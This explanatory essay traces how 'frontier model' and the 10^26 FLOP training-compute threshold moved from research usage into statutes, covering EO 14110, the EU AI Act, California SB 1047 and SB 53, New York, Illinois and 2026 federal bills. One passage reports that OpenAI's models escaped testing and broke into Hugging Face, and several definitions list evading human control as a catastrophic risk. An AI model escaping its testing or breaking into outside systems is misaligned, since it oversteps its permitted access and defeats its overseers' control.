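# How AI Safety Terms Change Once Laws and Company Policies Depend on Them

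## What happens to a technical term when a legal duty depends on it?

AI safety researchers use terms such as "frontier model" (one of the most capable models of its day), "dangerous capability" (an ability that could help someone cause grave harm), "autonomy" (how far a model can carry out a task without human direction) and "open-weight model" (one that anybody can download and run). These terms began as descriptions, but since 2023 legislators and AI companies have written them into statutes and company policies, where they determine which developers must report, test, secure or delay a model.

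*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor on how to regulate the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can serve many different applications. Its examples of frontier models in March 2025 included QwQ-32B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That September, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which owes much of its substance to the report. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). QwQ-32B almost certainly took far fewer, so it almost certainly isn't a frontier model under the law, even though the state's own advisers had called it one. The advisers used the term to describe a field, while the legislators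 needed a threshold that a company could check in advance.

### Compute, weights and safety frameworks

A language model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models against theft.

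Every adjustment takes arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of such steps that go into a model. It is a total, like miles driven, and not a speed. (Specialists mix the two up as well: an entry in Lenhart, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, expands the unit in the EU's AI Act as operations per second, which is a measure of how fast a chip works.)

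As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate total training compute in FLOP by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. The European Commission's guidelines match 10^23 FLOP with a model of one billion parameters and a large amount of data, which by this rule is about 17 trillion tokens. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens, about thirty times as many, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule works poorly for later stages of training, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that QwQ-32B fell short of 10^26.

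A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in different risk areas, and the safeguards required at each one. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Each company still defines its own thresholds, so the wording it chooses can carry legal consequences. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

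### From description to trigger

A trigger term is a word or phrase that creates or removes a duty or an exemption when it applies to a model, company or event. A description becomes a trigger term in several steps, and something can be lost at each step.

Drafters start with a target concept, which is what they want the term to cover. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. Nobody can measure that directly, and it changes with every release, so drafters look for a measurable proxy. For AI models, they have mostly chosen training compute. Rijo (2026), in the trade-press explainer *Explaining frontier model*, calls the term "a moving label that EU and US state laws pin to compute." The choice is reasonable, since models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. But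 *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Definitions that stack proxies in this way are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

The written definition then has to settle questions that the proxy leaves open, such as whether the count stops when the first training run ends. Under SB 53, the count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a stage in which the model learns from rewards for good answers). The statute defines a foundation model as one that a developer trained on a "broad data set" and designed for "generality of output", but Lenhart and colleagues expect disputes over both phrases.

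The developer's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret those phrases. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a policy may achieve little if each company alone decides whether the policy applies to it. SB 53 carries civil penalties, but these give a term practical force only if officials can identify violations and choose to act. If officials never challenge a company's interpretation of a term, that interpretation is what the term means in practice.

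### Four sources of drift

Drift is a growing gap between the target concept and what the operative wording covers. QwQ-32B's exclusion from SB 53 is not an example of drift, because the model already fell outside the law on the day the governor signed it. Drift develops afterwards, and it has four sources.

Lawmakers may openly redefine the term by amending the text. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to "covered models". In the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, a model was covered if it exceeded a compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as models that did. In the final version, it had to exceed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The label stayed the same, but the earlier test would have covered capable models that took little compute, while the later one would have exempted cheap models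 however much compute they took.

A term's legal meaning can change without any change to the statute. In 2010 the US Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor", a phrase in an energy-efficiency statute, to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and, as precedent then required, deferred to the department's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court has since abolished that kind of deference. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a court hearing the case today might compare the two readings and pick the better one. If it preferred the association's reading, the rule would no longer cover a 2-horsepower motor.

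**Regulated parties adapt.** Lenhart and colleagues report a worry about the EU's compute line, that it may lead developers to tune their models to fall just under it without making them any safer. Changing a product, a label or a reading so that the trigger does not apply, while the risk stays much the same, is avoidance. (The worry is a prediction about incentives. It is not evidence that anyone has done this.)

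**A legal definition can become outdated as technology changes.** In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold. The government raised it repeatedly, until the metric itself became obsolete and for several years the controls were, at best, ineffective. Something similar may be happening to California's compute threshold for frontier models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread gives the disclosure a narrower reading and says the largest Claude models may well exceed the threshold.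 Even on that reading, some models that engineers would call frontier in 2026 do not meet California's legal definition.

Distinguishing the sources of change matters because they need different remedies. A legislature can reverse an amendment, and a scheduled update can account for progress in hardware or algorithms, but neither does much to stop a company from rearranging its product each time the legal definition changes. The sources also overlap in practice. A developer that trains a strong model with less compute may be saving money, avoiding a legal duty, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the compute figure alone.

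### Why no wording is safe

Legal philosophers worked on part of this problem long before AI regulation. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart described the "open texture" of legal rules. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and careful drafting can reduce the doubtful cases but never eliminate them, because drafters cannot foresee everything. In Hart's example, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles or toy cars. Lon Fuller argued that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The EU's AI Act leaves similar room for doubt. To count as general-purpose, a model must be capable of "competently" performing a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 leave open how well it must perform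 them to qualify.

One response is to replace the term with a number. Lawyers distinguish precise rules ("do not exceed 100 kilometres an hour") from broad standards ("drive with reasonable care"). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used both for what it called dual-use foundation models. The standard was high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". The rule was a temporary threshold for the computing power used in training, meant to apply until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The standard stays close to the order's purpose, but developers cannot be sure whether it applies to a model, and can hardly begin to find out until the model has been built and tested. Before training starts, they can tell whether the rule applies, but it will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones because it imposes a sharp cutoff on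 a risk that varies continuously.

SB 53 shows how hard it is to combine a standard with a number. It requires a yearly review to keep "frontier model" applying to models that really are at the frontier, which is in effect a standard. But it also tells the reviewers to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify, all of which favour a number.

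The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a school that officials judge by test scores will teach to the test. AI laboratories are now debating this problem with pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on this score. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a laboratory under such a limit could leave its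 loss unchanged and put its effort into that stage. Loss would still measure text prediction, but a regulator could infer less from it about how capable the models were.

Replacing a broad standard with a number reduces the doubtful cases that come from open texture, but it exposes the rule to Goodhart's law. Some drafters therefore combine a number with a standard. The Commission's guidelines, for example, treat a compute figure as only an indication that a model is general-purpose, and allow for exceptions above and below it.

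### When a change of meaning is an improvement

"Frontier model" in its everyday sense is too vague to enforce. If a statute used the term without defining it, some companies would comply needlessly out of caution and others would break the law without knowing it. Defining the term by a numerical threshold changed its meaning, but for a legal duty the change was mostly an improvement.

Legislators may also correct a definition after learning something new. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has amended its data-breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats came in. SB 53 may be amended similarly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and lists which companies it should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it. According to *OpenAI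 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but has already asked for a tougher one, after its own models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November the Governor of California (2026), in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, put forward recommendations for mandatory standards and emergency shutdown powers, citing dozens of such incidents.

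An open amendment is not always a correction, though. The changes to SB 1047 followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, which may have been a good reason to narrow it but was not a discovery about which models are dangerous. To tell a correction from an erosion, one has to compare the wording with its purpose, and three questions are enough for that:

1. What was the term for?
2. What is the operative wording, including any official guidance on how to read it?
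3. Which models, companies or events does that wording catch now?

If the answers to questions 1 and 3 have diverged since the wording took effect, the term has drifted. If the wording no longer separates the cases it was meant to separate, the term has lost its meaning, even if it still appears often in the rules.

The first question is easy to answer too quickly. SB 53 was meant both to keep track of the most advanced systems and to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that these companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A dangerous model from a small firm could therefore fall outside the duties on large developers without any drift, because the legislature knowingly left that gap. The third question is harder because it requires facts about particular models, and outsiders can seldom measure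 training compute themselves.

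## How did "frontier model" become a number in law?

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues helped bring the term "frontier model" into the policy debate. In July 2023, their paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed rules for highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples were letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spreading tailored disinformation with hardly any instruction, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. They defined a frontier model by the harm it might do and did not mention its size.

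Even this definition left out some dangerous models, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules. Such a program isn't a foundation model, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit it better. The word "could" widened the definition to cover models whose dangers nobody had yet confirmed, because many of the proposed duties would begin before anyone had tested the model. The group conceded that its definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

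### The frontier as whatever comes next

Other documents used "frontier" differently that same month. On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. These applied to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks.

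Both definitions are relative, so they stay current as models improve, and nobody has to decide which abilities are dangerous. But they can include a harmless model because it is the most capable of its time and exclude a dangerous one because a more capable model exists. Read literally, the White House commitments did not apply to a company whose new model only matched GPT-4.

An earlier definition, which Anderljung and colleagues quote in a footnote, avoids part of this problem. It covers models that are close to the best existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities, because a new kind of model may have unexpected abilities even if it isn't the strongest. Under this definition, regulators would have to decide which differences matter, and they might need commercially sensitive information to do so.

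### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which later appeared in several American laws, is in an appendix to the 2023 paper. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether a rule would apply, so the rule could not depend on tests of the finished model. There was also no rigorous way to predict dangerous capabilities from a training plan. The appendix lists several options without recommending any. One was to treat any foundation model as potentially dangerous if its training took more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP".

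A page later, the group used the same figure for a different purpose. It suggested exempting every model below 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small developers would know they weren't covered. In a footnote, it estimated that this much computing would cost nearly $100 million or more.

They also expected a fixed compute threshold to become outdated. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute, so models under the threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. They suggested that a formula tied to benchmark results could lower the threshold, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also worried that a developer might publish a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute, and that someone else might then train it further.

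President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted 10^26 three months later. The order gives no reason for the figure, and the order's connection with the paper is an inference from the dates and the matching number. The Center for Data Innovation argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that the figure has no strong technical basis, and notes that no model on the market had crossed it when the order came out. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025.

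If "technical basis" means evidence that danger begins at 10^26 operations, the Center is right, and Anderljung and colleagues never suggested otherwise. The threshold still has a plausible rationale. Anderljung and colleagues had advised regulators to assume that the *next* generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to regulate. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold was roughly five times that. In October 2023, "more than 10^26" was a reasonable way to write "the next generation" as a number. But the threshold is fixed, so it stops describing the next generation as newer models are released.

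### One term with two definitions

The executive order called its category "dual-use foundation model", not "frontier model", and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out the order's two definitions of that category.

Under the first, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
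- it contained at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it was applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it showed, or somebody could easily modify it to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health or safety.

The order gave examples of such tasks similar to those in the 2023 paper but left out disinformation. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that refused to help with weapons still counted if it had the underlying ability.

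The second definition was the placeholder threshold: more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report to the government on models above these thresholds. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace them with other criteria but had not finished when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026), so the placeholder was the only test the reporting duty ever had. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore meet the first definition in full, including the part about weapons expertise, without its developer having to report it.

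The drafters set the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one because of the danger of the subject. It covered the specialised models that the 2023 paper had left to other laws. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the general threshold without the biological one.

### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and relies less on compute to define it. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, but must consider seven criteria when doing so, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

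The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, whereas the American placeholder alone determined whether a model was covered.

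*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American threshold served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules at around the same time. That doesn't explain why they chose a tenth of it. The lower figure put models of GPT-4's estimated size above the EU's threshold from the start. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

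The European definition also leaves out part of the original idea. "High impact" doesn't mean "dangerous", and a model can qualify partly because it is popular. But the definition does let a regulator consider what a model can do.

### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt also began with a test of ability. The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared a model with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Because the year was fixed, smaller and smaller training runs would have reached that standard as algorithms improved, and the law would have covered them without any amendment. This would have had much the same effect as the falling threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed.

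The Assembly replaced that test with the $100 million cost floor. In the 2023 paper, that figure had been only a rough estimate of what 10^26 operations would cost. The change would have had no effect at first, since a training run of that size cost more than $100 million, but the floor would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. The final bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

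Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he objected that a law aimed at "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also regulates models by size instead of danger.

In Newsom's defence, SB 53 requires much less, so a badly placed threshold does less damage. In *California's SB 53* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum lists the requirements dropped since the earlier bill, including the ability to shut a model down completely, safety requirements that applied before training, and annual outside audits. The remaining duties were mostly to publish and report.

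The definitions changed as SB 53 went through the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments that the bill's backers accepted to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology to the legislature. That power was limited in an earlier version quoted by CSIS, which allowed the Attorney General only to propose a remedy to the legislature if the office found that poorer developers or those well behind the frontier might create catastrophic risk.

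The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, also defines two kinds of developer based on the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, at least that much compute on it. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

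The statute uses the revenue threshold only to separate two sets of duties, although CSIS describes it as a condition for coverage. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor guide to whose model needs examining. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train the most capable model in the world and have to publish little more than the transparency report.

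Another amendment on the committee's list folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". The resulting definition reverses the logic of 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues counted a model as frontier if it might be dangerous enough. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with *a frontier model* will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Since a frontier model must have taken more than 10^26 operations, a smaller model cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it can do. The legislature had used "catastrophic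 risk" in its ordinary sense in its findings about smaller companies' models.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, and its definition stayed closer to SB 1047's. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, and it is a cheap way to reproduce much of a large model's ability. The duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million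 in total on compute for such models. These developers could not release a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced this scheme with California's language, removing both the cost floor and the distillation clause. Dropping the cost floor was an improvement, because the definition no longer shrinks as computing gets cheaper. But a model that inherits a frontier model's abilities through distillation now falls outside the definition unless its own training crosses 10^26 operations.

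CSIS links the clause to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a capable and apparently cheap Chinese model released in January 2025. It suggests that legislators dropped the clause because they realised other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. This guess is charitable to the legislators, because deleting a clause that covered only one such technique leaves the law covering none. A simpler explanation is that New York wanted to match California, which had no such clause.

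Illinois has since enacted SB 315 with the same threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, counts Illinois, California and New York as having frontier-AI oversight laws. Illinois also requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York considered and dropped. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, sets its thresholds by spending alone. It would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous 12 months. That would bring some cheap models from developers that spend heavily back into scope.

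### Congress and the White House in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft again set the frontier threshold at 10^26 operations. In July they introduced its frontier provisions separately as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The introduced text gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations. Read literally, that is 260, which every AI model in use would exceed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the intended figure, 10^26.

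The bill measures developers differently from California. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the preceding 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because the test counts spending, it largely covers well-funded start-ups with few customers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

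The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This makes danger a legal test again, but only for models already above the compute threshold, because the bill copies California's circular definition of catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the responsible official could raise the threshold but never lower it.

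Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new rival proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of the current proposals would.

The White House has gone back to defining frontier models by ability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark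 of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model is covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners, as another firm explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (Taft, 2026).

A voluntary scheme can use such a test because nobody has to know before training whether a model will pass it. But the category covers only one kind of danger, and outsiders cannot check which models belong to it. The scheme may also not be wholly voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

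### The definitions side by side

| Instrument | Term | Proxy and value | Who is covered | What follows | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Dual-use foundation model | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 on mainly biological sequence data (placeholder) | Companies developing such a model or intending to | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
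| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, with a rebuttable presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Providers of models that qualify or that the Commission designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 1047, final text (2024) | Covered model | Over 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million; separate lines for fine-tuned models | Developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors | Safety measures before training, shutdown capability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
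| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million yearly revenue for the upper tier | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | Frontier model; large developer | Over 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Developers with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Replaced by the March 2026 amendments |
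| New York RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | Frontier model; large frontier developer | As in California | Frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier model; large frontier developer | As in California | Frontier developers and third-party evaluators | Similar to California, plus compulsory third-party evaluation | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Federal oversight of frontier AI | Discussion draft; led to the FRONTIER Act |
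| FRONTIER Act, July text (2026) | Frontier model; large and very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations; upper tiers by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Transparency reports, then audits, then independent verification; emergency orders for any tier | Before the House; since revised |
| White House executive order (June 2026) | Covered frontier model | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Developers that volunteer | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Signed 2 June 2026 |

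## Does the legal "frontier" still match the real one?

California, New York and Illinois set the frontier at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. By the end of 2026, there was evidence that the American threshold was missing some of the best models. This was better supported than the 2025 forecasts that it would soon cover far too many.

### A worked example

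Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The usual estimate multiplies the two together and then by six:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

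An initial training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is nine times the EU's threshold and 10 per cent below the American one. If the developer then uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model in California. SB 53 also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so a company that plans the extra training from the start comes under the law sooner than one that decides on it later, even if they end up with the same model.

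This calculation counts only *active* parameters. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below both lines. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses a line.

It also matters who does the training. Suppose one company publishes the weights of the 9 × 10^25 model and a second company uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model is over California's threshold. But under the wording that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. On a natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer even though the result is a frontier model, so nobody has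 any duties.

(The EU may not even add up the same things. The recitals to its AI Act count the computing that goes into generating synthetic training data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and is silent on synthetic data.)

### How many models are above each line?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. In one of the most careful public counts, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by about the middle of 2025. Its researchers checked recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of the benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. They could not rule out another 22 models, though these were probably below 10^25 FLOP.

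Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had numerical estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the American legal threshold of 10^26 in the middle.

Epoch could do a calculation like the one above when a developer had disclosed either the parameters and the amount of data, or the hardware and the length of the run. For many of the other models, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

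More fundamentally, inferring compute from benchmark scores assumes that the two rise together. If a developer gets more capability from less compute, the method will overstate how much compute it used. Epoch recognised this, so it made no such estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. For the same reason, counts based on this method are weak evidence on whether compute still tracks capability.

Outsiders can disagree about even the basic facts. A Brookings explainer on SB 53 says the 10^26 threshold is several orders of magnitude above any current model. But Epoch estimates that GPT-4 was within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023 and that Grok-3 was well past it before SB 53 became law.

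Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects the number of models above each threshold in future years. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from trends in investment, chip performance and the length of runs. It then distributes the year's other models below that run, in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counts the models above each threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The two alternative scenarios vary investment, the number of models released and how many of them come close to the largest run.

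| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These counts cover "notable" models, meaning ones that are state of the art, widely used, highly cited, very expensive or historically important. Epoch counts each large training run once, however many variants the developer makes from it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted variants separately would have more models to oversee. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to expand their capacity or move the threshold.

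In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick also noted that cheaper computing could bring more developers within the law, and explained SB 53's yearly review as a response to this "scope creep". In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation was still objecting that a threshold meant for a handful of systems was on course to cover a couple of hundred. It called the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk.

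### Leading models below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models led the field in capability. This is consistent with what Kaplan published for Anthropic the same month.

If Epoch's estimate is about right, each of these Claude models took less than a quarter of the compute that xAI had used to train Grok-3 by February 2025. Epoch's median trend would put the largest training runs of late 2026 well above 10^27 FLOP. Some company may have done a run of that size, and the projection of 30 models over the American threshold may still prove right. But a developer could evidently lead the field without a run that large.

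The disclosure leaves a good deal open. "Most" is not "all", and the largest Claude models may be over the line. "Released" leaves out anything that Anthropic trained and kept for itself. Being below 10^26 could mean 9 × 10^25, a near miss that a small adjustment would fix, or it could mean something much lower. A total for one model doesn't reveal whether a larger model helped to teach it. And this is one company's account of its own models, at a time when the company was arguing for a lower threshold. (That last point probably shouldn't count for much, since the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.)

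Under California's law, a company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and it remains one even if its later models are smaller. But it has to publish a transparency report only for each new *frontier model*, so it could release a more capable model trained below that threshold without publishing a report. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but another company might not.

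### Why compute and capability separate

The main reason is that algorithms improve. Epoch cites estimates of the pace that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Over the three years since Executive Order 14110 set the line at 10^26, that compounds to between about 6-fold and 150-fold. A level of ability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 might therefore take between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 in late 2026. The EU's line would still cover such a model on the slowest estimate, but on the fastest the model would fall below the line by a factor of fifteen.

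The right direction for updating the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If the law is meant to cover a small group of leading developers, the threshold should rise as more companies can afford large runs. That is the Center for Data Innovation's complaint about hundreds of models. But if the law is meant to cover models above some level of danger, the threshold should fall as that level gets cheaper to reach. SB 53 partly serves both purposes, and a fixed number can be too low for the first and too high for the second at the same time.

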